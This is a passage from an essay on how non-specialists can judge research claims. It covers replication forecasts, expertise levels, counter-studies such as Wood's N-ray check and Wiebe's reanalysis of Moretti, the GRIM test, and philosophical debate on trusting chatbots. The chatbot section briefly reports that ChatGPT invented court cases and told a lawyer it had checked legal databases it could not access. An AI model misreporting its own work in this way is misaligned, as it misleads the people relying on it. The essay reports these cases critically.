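An outsider might hope to do better than the average for a field by judging how plausible a finding sounds. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested this with 233 people who had no doctorate in psychology. Participants read short, plain descriptions of the hypothesis, method and main result of 27 prominent studies. Other researchers had already repeated all 27 and replicated the results of 14. For each study, participants predicted whether it would replicate and rated their confidence.

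Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for someone who always predicted success. Participants who also saw a Bayes factor and a phrase such as "moderate evidence" were right 67 per cent of the time. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under the hypothesis than without it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, participants tended to be too optimistic, which lowered their accuracy.

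They did much better on studies where most of them agreed. *Preprint*, the researchers' post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, reports that nine of the ten studies participants were most confident would replicate did so, and none of the four they most doubted did. Opinion was divided on the other 13, of which five replicated. But a lone reader doesn't know what 233 other people think. A person who is right 59 per cent of the time provides a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 if their errors are equally common in both directions, which is close to that of the 60 per cent outsider in the earlier examples. The reader of the invented trial shouldn't use such a hunch to adjust the 39 per cent, because the 20 per cent starting estimate already includes the treatment's plausibility.

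Researchers have also used prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price estimates the probability that it will. Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, reports that four earlier sets of markets were 73 per cent accurate over 103 replications, and that surveys did slightly worse. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked predictions against 37 replications and found that markets were 73 per cent accurate and groups that discussed each claim in a structured way were 68 per cent accurate.

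Prediction markets can also overestimate how many findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied 28 classic findings, of which 57 per cent replicated. The markets had predicted 70 per cent and the surveys 65 per cent, and the researchers found only suggestive evidence that either method could predict which findings would replicate.

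Experience doesn't seem to help much. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners classified 69 per cent of claims correctly and experienced participants 61 per cent, though average accuracy didn't differ significantly. These projects used different studies, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But laypeople who know how strong the evidence is seem to come fairly close to the specialists, perhaps because outsiders can see much of what helps anyone predict replication. Even 73 per cent accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7.

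### Reading the papers without knowing the field

An outsider who wants to do better might read more of the specialist literature. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give reasons to doubt that this is enough. They distinguish several levels of knowledge about a field, which *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarises:

1. **Beer-mat knowledge** is a fact that someone can repeat but not use. Knowing how a bishop moves doesn't make anyone a chess player.
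2. **Popular understanding** comes from sources such as popular books and journalism. It goes deeper, but is reliable only for settled science.
3. **Primary source knowledge** comes from reading the field's own papers. The reader may not know which of them matter to specialists.
4. **Interactional expertise** is the ability to discuss the field as specialists do without being able to do the work.
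5. **Contributory expertise** is the ability to do the work.

People can reach the first three levels by reading. The last two require spending time with specialists, because they depend on knowledge that specialists share but don't write down. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) returns to the origins of interactional expertise, the level Collins reached in gravitational-wave physics.

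Collins had spent decades talking to the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, but he had never done their work. In a test made public in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins. The test was small, and the questions didn't require him to calculate or build anything. Still, it suggests that someone can learn to judge and discuss a field's claims without practising in it, and that fluent talk is poor evidence that the speaker can do the work.

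Thabo Mbeki's reading on AZT shows what can go wrong at the third level. In October 1999, as president of South Africa, he told the upper house of parliament that a large volume of scientific literature described the drug as toxic enough to endanger health, and he urged members to read this literature on the internet. His government declined to provide AZT to pregnant women with HIV in public hospitals, although a trial published in 1994 had found that it reduced transmission from mother to baby by about two thirds.

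The papers were real, and AZT does have serious side effects. But specialists had already weighed these risks and concluded that the benefits of preventing transmission outweighed them. Some of the drug's fiercest critics denied that HIV causes AIDS, and most AIDS researchers no longer took them seriously. A reader can't learn this from their papers, which have data and references like any others. Mbeki thought specialists were still debating a question they had already settled. Anderson's advice to look for a consensus would have served him better than reading the papers did.

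The ACT UP activists whom Hicks describes were also outsiders, and AZT was one of the drugs they had to learn about. But they spent years meeting and arguing with AIDS researchers, so they had the chance to learn what specialists took seriously. For a patient without that much time, it is more practical to ask somebody who regularly talks to specialists whether the field takes a paper seriously.

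A reviewer in American Scientist objects that Collins and Evans's levels make sense when one specialty clearly covers a problem, but less sense when several compete. The decision about AZT involved virology, obstetrics and health economics, and someone fluent in one of these fields might still misjudge the others. So the levels are of limited help to an outsider deciding whom to ask. The objection doesn't help Mbeki's case, since he wasn't fluent in any of these fields.

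### One-sided rigour

One risk of teaching outsiders to find faults in research is that they can then reject any result they dislike, since every study has some weakness. A believer in intelligent design can learn to find faults in every paper on evolution and never ask the same questions of papers that support intelligent design. The McGill office warns that people can be very lenient toward a bad study if they find its conclusion comforting.

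The damage grows as the reader reads more studies. Suppose two equally good trials compare treatments A and B, and one favours A while the other favours B. If each result should have a likelihood ratio of 2.6, they cancel out, and a reader who started at 50 per cent should stay there. But a reader who hopes that A is better might take the first trial at face value, with a ratio of 16, and look for bias only in the second, reducing its ratio to 2.6. The odds for A then become 16/2.6, or about 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. After another such pair of trials, the reader will be more than 97 per cent sure of A, although the evidence is evenly balanced.

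Judging a study's method before looking at its result helps a reader avoid faulting the method just because the result is unwelcome. The reader can decide from the description of a trial how much bias to allow for, then keep to that number whichever way the trial came out. Someone who has already seen the result can ask whether they would have raised the same objection if it had gone the other way. The temptation remains, because the reader still chooses the number.

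Base rates leave readers less room to choose which findings to believe, if they apply them to every study. Someone who dismisses a reassuring study because half of such findings fail to replicate must apply the same rate to a study that reports harm. Studies of replication need the same scrutiny. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their own replications and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent, so a reader could pick a rate to support either praise or condemnation of social science.

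## Recognise what cannot be settled without a counter-study

An outsider who has read a trial report as closely as they can might put the chance that the treatment works at 39 per cent. Rereading the report won't help much, because the estimate depends largely on how reliable the researchers and their methods are, and the report contains little evidence about that. Someone who can't test a result has no grounds for more confidence in it than they have in the people and methods that produced it.

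That is enough for near certainty about the next eclipse, but the limit for the invented trial is much lower. Even if the reader learned that the researchers had no bias, the estimate would rise only to 80 per cent.

Getting past that point takes a counter-study, which means any new test, reanalysis or experiment made to find out whether a published claim survives a challenge. Suppose a second team with no ties to the first repeats the trial, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, and a failure has a ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21. The reader's 39 per cent corresponds to odds of about 0.64 to 1, so the new odds are

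- after a success, 0.64 × 16 = 10.3, a probability of about 91 per cent;
- after a failure, 0.64 × 0.21 = 0.135, a probability of about 12 per cent.

The reader can also calculate the chance of each outcome in advance. The second trial will succeed with probability 0.39 × 0.80 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 34 per cent. Success would raise the estimate to 91 per cent and failure would lower it to 12 per cent, but weighted by their probabilities, these average 39 per cent, which is the estimate the reader already had. Reasoning about the second trial therefore doesn't change the estimate, so someone has to run the trial.

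It also matters who runs the counter-study. If the second team turns 30 per cent of its null results into favourable ones, as the reader assumes the first team did, a success has a ratio of only 2.6 and raises the estimate to 62 per cent. A failure still lowers it to 12 per cent, because a team with this kind of bias hides the same share of its null results whether or not the treatment works. The null results it does report are therefore as informative as anyone else's. An outsider can accept a manufacturer's report that its own drug failed while giving less weight to a report that it succeeded.

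### From the article to the laboratory

In *Science in Action*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1987) gives the reader of a technical article three choices. Most readers give up, others go along with the article and use its claims in their own work, and a very few go back over the research behind it. To show what it takes to go beyond reading, Latour follows an imagined member of this last group, whom he calls the dissenter.

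The dissenter doubts a graph in an article about endorphin, a brain substance that is supposed to act like morphine. He visits the professor who wrote it, who shows him a stylus drawing regular peaks on paper. Technicians keep a piece of guinea pig gut alive in a glass chamber, where it goes on contracting, and each contraction sends out an electric pulse that moves the stylus. When the professor injects endorphin, the peaks shrink. When he adds naloxone, a drug that counteracts morphine, they recover.

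So far the dissenter has seen only a dip in a line. Many other chemicals might produce the same dip, or the professor might have mixed up two syringes and injected morphine twice. So the dissenter injects morphine and endorphin himself, and gets the same dip both times. He asks how anyone knows what is in the vial marked endorphin. The professor shows him a record book with a matching code, then the glass columns that separate the brain extract into samples, and then a machine called a liquid chromatograph, whose chart shows a single peak if a sample is pure. The dissenter accepts that the sample is pure but asks how they know it is endorphin. The professor replies that only two of the pure samples affected the gut, and that the effect matched morphine's. When he adds that the laboratory had repeated the work 32 times, the dissenter thanks him and leaves.

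Each objection requires more resources than the last. The dissenter needed a good library to dispute the article. To dispute the dip in the line, he would need guinea pigs, surgical lamps, electronics, technicians, scarce purified endorphin and the skill to use them all. To go further, he would have to question the chromatograph and the optics behind it, which thousands of other laboratories rely on.

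Latour thinks the dissenter gives up because he has run out of time and allies, but some of his checks also gave him evidence. By making the injections himself, he ruled out a slip by the professor, which should make him more confident in the result. But he dropped his doubts about the chromatograph partly because everyone in the room was getting angry, which has no bearing on whether the machine works. An outsider who hears that nobody has challenged a result should ask whether people tried and failed or found it too expensive to try.

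A dissenter who persists has to build a better laboratory than the author's, which Latour calls a counter-laboratory. Andrew Schally claimed to have found a substance that triggers the release of growth hormone, based on cartilage growth in rats' shinbones. His rival Roger Guillemin got erratic results from the same test, and cartilage might also grow for other reasons. Guillemin switched to pituitary cells in a dish and used a radioactive method to measure the hormone they released, which took several technicians and up to a week. Challenging this new test took much more than the little training in physiology that anyone would need to find fault with the cartilage test.

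A counter-study in physics can cost even more. Raymond Davis's detector for neutrinos from the sun, a huge tank in an old gold mine in South Dakota, cost $600,000 in 1964. Latour expects such costs to keep rising because scientists build the results of one dispute into the equipment for the next.

### Wood and the missing prism

But some counter-studies are easy to do. At the start of the twentieth century René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. Other researchers worked out theories of the rays and proposed medical uses. Several well-known physicists, including Lord Kelvin and William Crookes, tried to produce the rays and failed. Their failures didn't settle the matter, since a physicist who can't get an effect may lack the practical skill, like the laser builders Collins studied who had only written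 instructions.

The American physicist Robert Wood had failed too, and in 1904 he went to Nancy to watch. Blondlot used a prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, which he observed in a darkened room. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood secretly removed the prism and asked him to repeat the observation. Blondlot reported the same pattern. After several more such demonstrations, Wood wrote to *Nature* that he had seen nothing to suggest the rays existed.

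If N-rays were real, the pattern should have changed or vanished without the prism. Blondlot's report that it was unchanged was therefore close to impossible if the rays existed, and quite likely if he was imagining the pattern. Wood had obtained evidence with an enormous likelihood ratio against N-rays in a few minutes. He could do this so easily because the apparatus relied on a human eye. A similar trick would have achieved less in the endorphin laboratory, where a stylus recorded the result.

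To refute N-rays, Wood had to be in the laboratory and know enough optics to see which part of the apparatus mattered. Someone who read about N-rays in a newspaper had neither advantage and could only wait for a person like Wood to investigate.

### Latour's view of facts

Latour's views on facts put some people off this argument. He defines reality as whatever resists attempts to change it, until someone makes a stronger attempt. He points out that scientists can't settle an open dispute by appealing to nature, because both sides claim that nature supports them. Once the dispute is over, they say that nature settled it. He concludes that while a controversy lasts, nature can be treated only as its consequence, never as its cause.

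Latour's observation about disputes is fair. Schally and Guillemin each said that their own molecule was the real one, and an onlooker had no direct way to check. But his conclusion is hard to accept if it means that winning the dispute makes a claim true. Blondlot kept seeing the pattern without the prism because N-rays did not exist, either before Wood's visit or after it. Bacteria were already causing ulcers in 1975, when every challenge to the acid theory was failing. Latour can reply that his rule is only for people who study science while a dispute is open and shouldn't rely on hindsight, since he is happy to talk like a realist about settled science. On that reading, the rule is harmless, but we learn little from it about what facts are.

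The reader of the trial doesn't need to settle this question. The argument about counter-studies relies only on Latour's description of what it takes to test a claim, which a firm realist can accept. The calculation even assumes a modest realism, because the 39 per cent is the probability that the treatment works, and whether it works doesn't depend on who wins the argument about it.

### An agent that recalculated 111 papers

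Latour's visit to the laboratory is a story, so it can't show how often reading is enough. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Huang gave an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, the agent had to read the full text, write a plan, redo the calculations from scratch and compare its results with the published ones.

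Nobody asked the agent to criticise the papers, but it raised 88 substantive concerns across 47 of them (42 per cent). Huang then sorted the concerns by when they first appeared.

| When the agent raised the concern | Number |
|---|---|
| While reading | 3 |
| After a calculation failed | 22 |
| After a calculation worked and the agent compared it with the paper | 49 |
| After cross-checking | 14 |

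So 85 of the 88 came only after the agent had calculated something. One of the other three was due to a corrupted file. The remaining two concerned an energy at least a thousand times too large to be physically possible and a paper that left out the atomic positions needed to repeat the work.

A paper on tungsten disulphide shows why calculation found so much more. The paper put the splitting between two energy levels at 571 thousandths of an electronvolt, whereas the agent calculated 429 and experiments give 400 to 410. The agent's method was probably not the cause of the discrepancy, because its result for a sister material came within 2 per cent of the paper's. The number 571 looks ordinary on the page, and only a reader who already knew the experimental value could have objected to it.

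That exception affects what the study implies about people. A specialist knows many such values and would probably catch more errors by reading than the agent did. The agent was also instructed to reproduce the papers, so it had little reason to write down doubts as it read.

Another part of the same study suggests that the orders made a difference. Huang gave a fresh agent a paper on very small transistors, along with working programs for repeating the calculations, and asked it to examine the paper and list its concerns before using any tools. It listed 14. One was that the authors had assumed, in a single sentence, that the electrical contacts had no resistance. When the agent worked out the consequences, the paper's main claim about its smallest transistor no longer held under realistic conditions. Another was that the authors' method underestimates a quantity called the band gap. The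 agent expected a larger gap to make the transistor switch more sharply. When it ran the calculation, the gap rose by 69 per cent, but the switching became slightly less sharp.

Reading can therefore raise many doubts, but it is much worse at showing which of them matter. Huang also cites an earlier test in which models that only read papers found about 21 per cent of errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. An outsider is worse off still, with neither the specialist's remembered values nor the agent's means to calculate.

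Two other things limit what anyone can infer from the 42 per cent. The figure counts the agent's concerns, some of which may have been mistaken. The papers were also unusually easy to test. The agent had a few hours for each, while repeating a clinical trial can take years.

### Moretti's technology clusters

In social science, a counter-study may need only the original data and somebody willing to spend months on them. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti used records of 109,846 American inventors to study whether they produce more when many others in their field work nearby. He concluded that inventors who move to a city with a large cluster produce more and better patents. By his main estimate, an inventor in a cluster twice the size produces about 5 per cent more patents.

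The charity Coefficient Giving used the study as its main evidence on technology clusters when deciding what housing policy work to fund, since housing costs affect how many people can live in those clusters. It hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the study slightly. In *Moretti replication published in AER* (2026), Wiebe describes how he instead kept finding problems, ten in all.

Two of them were serious. A correlation between cluster size and patents doesn't show that clusters make inventors more productive, because the most promising inventors may choose to live in big clusters, or a local subsidy may both attract inventors and pay for their research. Moretti had used a separate analysis to address each possibility. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, Wiebe (2026) found that both analyses were flawed.

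If bigger clusters help inventors patent more, inventors who move to one should start to patent more after the move. If rising stars choose bigger clusters, the increase should begin before the move. Moretti's model didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. Wiebe built a model that did and found no effect.

**Growth in other cities.** Moretti used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to try to isolate changes in cluster size that local subsidies couldn't have caused. The code should have compared each city with itself a year earlier, but the data wasn't sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

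The claim about better patents also failed. Moretti measured a patent's quality by the logarithm of the number of times later patents cited it. Zero has no logarithm, so his code added 0.00001 to every count. The logarithm of 0.00001 is about −11.5, so going from zero citations to one raised the measure about 17 times as much as going from one to two. Wiebe used a method that treats the two steps alike and reports in the journal's appendix that the effect reversed, with patents from larger clusters receiving fewer citations.

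Hardly any of this was visible in the article. A very attentive reader might have noticed that it gives the main estimate as 0.0676, 0.0669 and 0.0662 in different places. The estimates varied because the code produced a slightly different dataset each time it ran. But they are so close that most readers would have attributed the differences to rounding or a small change of sample, and nothing about them suggests the sorting error.

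Some of the mistakes worked against Moretti's conclusion. Correcting one made the estimated benefit of clusters larger, and correcting another showed that the benefit was much greater in big clusters than he had reported. This pattern looks more like carelessness than a wish to get a particular answer.

Wiebe did not show that clusters have no effect, either. He notes that his null result for movers could have arisen because the data sometimes record a move that didn't happen. He concludes that the correlation may not be causal, and advises readers not to let the paper change their minds much. Its likelihood ratio has fallen close to 1, so someone who trusted it should go back to what they thought before reading it.

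Wiebe emailed Moretti about the movers in July 2023 and got no answer. By January 2024 his criticisms were public, and the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2024) had drawn attention to them. Moretti later refereed Wiebe's comment for the journal that had published the original paper, and Wiebe says he gave some useful feedback. That journal, the American Economic Review (2026), printed the comment in its July issue, whose contents list no reply from Moretti. A post on the same blog, *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), praised the journal and said this almost never happens.

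Wiebe then tested whether chatbots could have done his job (*Can AI do replications?*, 2026). For each of the ten problems, he gave two versions of ChatGPT the article and the relevant code, and asked whether the method was sound and the code correct. He also gave a combined file to Refine, a tool for checking academic papers. He marked their answers out of ten.

| Problem | GPT5.2 | GPT5.4 | Refine |
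|---|---|---|---|
| Data not sorted by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong model for movers | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Different dataset on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Measurement of citations | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Comparison of large and small clusters | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Average for all ten problems | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

All three found the sorting error by reading the code, without running it, and that error was enough to show that one of the two key analyses was worthless as it stood. None of them recognised that the model for movers was the wrong kind. An outsider with the files and a chatbot could therefore have learned something important that was not apparent from the article, but they could not have learned what the correct analysis would show.

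Wiebe made ChatGPT's task easier by choosing the right files each time. He also tested only for missed problems, so nobody knows how often the chatbots would have objected to correct code. An outsider given a list of ten alleged errors can't easily tell which are real. Papers in economic theory may be harder for chatbots to check, since they have no code. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published theory papers with known errors. No model found a true error without a good deal of human guidance.

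### Borrowing other people's counter-studies

One could reply that outsiders needn't do the testing themselves. After Wood published his letter, anyone could stop believing in N-rays without doing an experiment. Coefficient Giving paid Wiebe to look at the patent data rather than reanalysing them itself. Scientists have rivals who would be glad to find them wrong, and outsiders can use the rivals' work.

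This is right, so the original claim needs widening. What an outsider can conclude depends on how reliable the people who produced a result are, and also on how reliable those who have tried to overturn it are. The counter-study still has to exist, and the outsider still has to trust whoever did it, since few readers of Wiebe's comment will rerun his code.

Borrowing is harder when nobody has published a challenge. The lack of a challenge supports a claim only to the extent that somebody would have published one if the claim were false. Suppose that nobody would refute a treatment that works, and that if it doesn't work, there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival would have shown this by now. The lack of a refutation then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, and raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the treatment works from 39 per cent to 56 per cent. If the chance of a refutation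 is only 5 per cent, the ratio is 1/0.95 and the estimate rises to 40 per cent.

For many papers the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Moretti's article appeared in a leading economics journal with its code available, yet more than two years passed before Wiebe's criticisms drew public attention. Wiebe had looked at it closely only because someone paid him to.

A lack of objections to a claim is stronger evidence when other people's work would fail if the claim were false. Latour points out that scientists turn settled results into tools. The endorphin experiment used morphine as its standard of comparison and a piece of gut that physiologists already knew would keep contracting outside the animal. If either had behaved differently from what earlier researchers reported, the experiment would have gone noticeably wrong. When hundreds of laboratories use a result every week, each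 use serves as a counter-study that takes little extra work. The invented treatment has not yet been used this way, and neither had Moretti's estimate, since a charity that funds the wrong housing policy gets no clear signal of its mistake.

An outsider can also look for a separate study of the same question. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) reports that when top inventors move into an area, local inventors become more productive. This result relies partly on differences in state taxes and doesn't depend on Moretti's code, so it gives an outsider a reason to think clusters may have an effect after all. But it concerns the arrival of top inventors, not the size of a cluster, and an outsider has to trust its code, as readers of Moretti's article did in 2021.

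### Checks that need no laboratory

The other reply is that some counter-studies are simple enough for an outsider to carry out, and may need only patience. Michela Giorcelli published a paper in 2019 on a programme that sent Italian managers to the United States after the Second World War. It stated that the programme was limited to five provinces and took 1,275 managers. Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers: Comment*, went to the archives the paper cites and found no evidence for either statement. The programme appeared to have been much smaller, and he could not locate the records of the firms and people who took part. In response, Giorcelli supplied images of documents from the 1950s. Cantoni reports that several show features of digital typesetting, and that the letters in one match a computer font.

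Rerunning the paper's code would not have raised these questions, because the code starts from the data and Cantoni was asking where the data came from. Comparing a typeface with a computer font requires no knowledge of economics. But the images came out because Cantoni challenged the paper, and a reader of the 2019 paper would not have had them.

Other checks need only the numbers printed in a report. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised one called the GRIM test, for averages of whole numbers. Suppose a paper states that 28 people rated something on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the mean was 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 28 by 5.19 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But

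- 145/28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18;
- 146/28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21.

No set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean of 5.19. Anyone with a calculator can check this without knowing what people rated or relying on anyone's honesty.

An impossible mean shows that something in the report is wrong, but not what. If one person skipped the question, there were only 27 ratings, and 140/27 is 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. If each person's score was itself the average of three questions, there were 84 answers, and 436/84 also rounds to 5.19. The authors may also have mistyped a digit or made the number up. An outsider who finds an impossible mean can reasonably ask the authors about it. If several means in one paper are impossible, the outsider has good reason to stop relying on the paper until the authors answer.

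Passing the test counts for a paper much less than failing counts against it. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so the test will catch 72 per cent of means typed at random. With 80 people it will catch only 20 per cent, and with 100 or more it will catch none, because every pair of decimals is possible. Someone who invents a full set of ratings and averages them correctly will pass whatever the sample size. The test would also have missed the errors in Moretti's code, since a computer can calculate the wrong quantity with correct arithmetic.

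## Decide what kind of source a language model is

Few readers will visit an archive or check printed averages with a calculator, but they can paste the trial report into a chatbot and ask whether the treatment works in a minute. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that a company trains on huge amounts of text and then adjusts using people's feedback until it answers questions in ordinary language. Suppose the chatbot answers that the treatment works.

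The arithmetic depends only on this sentence's likelihood ratio, not on what produced the sentence. But the reader doesn't know the ratio. People have long practice at guessing how reliable a doctor or a thermometer is, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is enough like either for the same methods to work.

### Testimony, instrument reading or hearsay

Some philosophers count a chatbot's answers as testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends this view. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, explains that if the answers can't be testimony, then nothing in the theory of testimony can justify believing them. But even if they are testimony, that alone gives the reader little reason to believe them. Burge's case for default trust rests on the idea that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational being behind it, which is in doubt with a chatbot.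 Hume's followers would ask for a record of accuracy, as they would with any witness.

If a language model's answer is more like a reading on a gauge, the reader needs reason to think the instrument is accurate for this kind of measurement. The comparison is imperfect because a blood analyser measures only a few substances, whereas a chatbot answers questions about anything, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) use a category between testimony and an instrument reading, which they call quasi-testimony. They allow that devices can assert things under some conditions, although devices differ from people in four relevant ways. Weng Hong thinks this category is unnecessary.

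Others see a chatbot's answer as a report of what many people have written. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) quotes Eunice Yiu and collaborators, who call chatbots "cultural technologies" and compare them to writing, print and libraries. On this view, a belief that comes from a chatbot is only as well justified as the writing behind it. That helps someone asking whether HIV causes AIDS. But almost everything written about the invented treatment comes from the researchers who tested it, so a reader who has seen their report and then asks a chatbot may be getting their account twice. The view also fits some answers badly, because a chatbot can produce a statement that nobody ever wrote, and Huang's agent obtained new results when it redid the calculations in published papers.

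Fintan Mallory, whom Magnus also discusses, thinks that people who read a chatbot's output as assertions are engaging in make-believe. Mallory accepts that this view doesn't settle whether they should believe the output. Schneider (2025) answers that language models don't confer justification at all.

These views differ on who is responsible when an answer is wrong. People are responsible for their own testimony, and a manufacturer or an operator may be responsible for a faulty instrument. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that nobody can hold a machine to account for its statements, so its statements can justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for them. That condition seems too strict. If a chatbot had answered thousands of questions like yours correctly, you would have good grounds for believing its next answer even if the company disclaimed all responsibility.

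But the reader does lose a safeguard, because Hume thought the shame of being caught helps keep witnesses honest, and a chatbot has no such motive. In practice, whoever passes the answer on tends to take the blame. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that people who hand over part of their research to AI remain responsible for mistakes in the result, though the AI's designers may sometimes share the responsibility. A reader who believes a chatbot in private has nobody to complain to if the answer is wrong.

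*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on these debates, doubts that revising concepts such as testimony to fit AI does much to solve the important questions. That seems right for an outsider, who needs evidence of how often answers like the model's are correct, whatever we call them.

### Why familiar checks fail

Magnus asks when someone should believe a chatbot without confirmation from another source. He doubts that an overall accuracy figure would help, because chatbots differ, companies keep changing them, and their answers depend on the topic and the wording of the question. He therefore turns to five methods people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that none works well for chatbots.

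Magnus says that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models how people talk but not the world they talk about. If you trained a language model on chess games and chatter about chess, it might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. A critic can point out that Kenneth Li and collaborators trained a model only on recorded games of Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training also includes debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which may influence the move it recommends.

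A chatbot can learn to write like a physicist without learning physics, so its style is a less reliable clue to expertise than a person's usually is. People who have learned to write like physicists have normally learned some physics too.

Readers can use plausibility to reject a chatbot's answers but not to confirm them. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and anyone can see from the names that this is wrong. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that may be reason enough to believe it, but Magnus says a chatbot makes no distinction between asserting and guessing.

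Another method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to check a source on what you already know and then trust it on the rest. It works for people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours does. But it misled him with ChatGPT. When he asked about the thesis without any lead-in, the chatbot answered that it had no information. When he first asked about a better-known, related argument, it described that argument well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible.

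Finally, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

His examples are old and come from ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot told one of the lawyers it had checked the legal databases, but it had no access to them. Systems that can look things up or run programs, like Huang's agent, can base their answers on more than words. The argument about style holds up much better, since chatbots still write fluently when they are wrong. So does the one about calibration, though poor calibration is less of a problem if you test a chatbot on questions very like the one you want answered.

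### Artificial epistemic authorities

Rico Hauswald thinks some AI systems may nevertheless be authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out Hauswald's reasoning before attacking it. The standard view is that an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. Knowing requires believing, and language models seem to have no beliefs, so they can't be authorities. Yet people's dealings with chatbots closely resemble a novice's dealings with an expert. Hauswald considers denying that the systems are authorities or granting that they have beliefs, but instead changes the definition of an authority. In his account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth strong enough to base a belief on, which is appropriate if the outputs are reliably connected with the truth.

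In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that accuracy alone does not make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. Goldman's definition of an expert includes the skill to answer new questions. A system may do well on familiar questions without that skill, which could matter to an outsider with an unusual one.

The best-known objection comes from Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (a different Hicks from the one who wrote about ACT UP). *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Mizrahi argues that if language models are bullshit machines, they don't deserve the respect we give to authorities. He adds that they can't deserve it if they are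 unable to take responsibility for what they produce.

Hauswald's reply, published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in January 2026, asks in its title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". This is a good question, because Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's lack of concern for the truth, and a thermometer can be reliable without any such concern. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes that we drop Frankfurt's approach and judge language models by the quality of their outputs. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to the label on the grounds that the outputs aren't assertions. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, thinks that people can learn even from bullshit when checking the claim is within their own "epistemic reach". An outsider can check whether a quotation is genuine, but can seldom check whether a statistical method was the right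 one.

The bullshit objection is still a useful warning. People who care about the truth often notice when they are out of their depth and say so, whereas a source without that concern may go wrong with no change of tone. Mizrahi mentions a proposal by He and Yang that allows for this. Under it, a belief based on an artificial statement, even without a reason to doubt it, is justified only if the system is robustly disposed to be cautious as well as accurate.

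Reliability therefore seems to be enough, provided that the reader has evidence of it for the question at hand. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but can't be a credible ordinary testifier. These claims are consistent because we take a stranger's word about the way to the hotel with almost no evidence, whereas we need evidence that a chatbot is reliable on each subject before we trust it.

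### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

If some AI systems are authorities, the dispute over preemption starts again. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that a recognised AI authority's output should replace your own reasons. The argument from track records looks even stronger here than it does for people, since some systems are more accurate than human specialists, never get tired and improve faster. Lange rejects the view all the same, because he thinks that AI makes three familiar objections to preemption worse:

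- **Missed reasons.** An authority may not have considered something you know. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so its users assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- **Bad authorities.** People can get stuck with an authority they should never have trusted. Human authorities sometimes give themselves away by contradicting themselves, but Lange says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, and they may also control what their users see.
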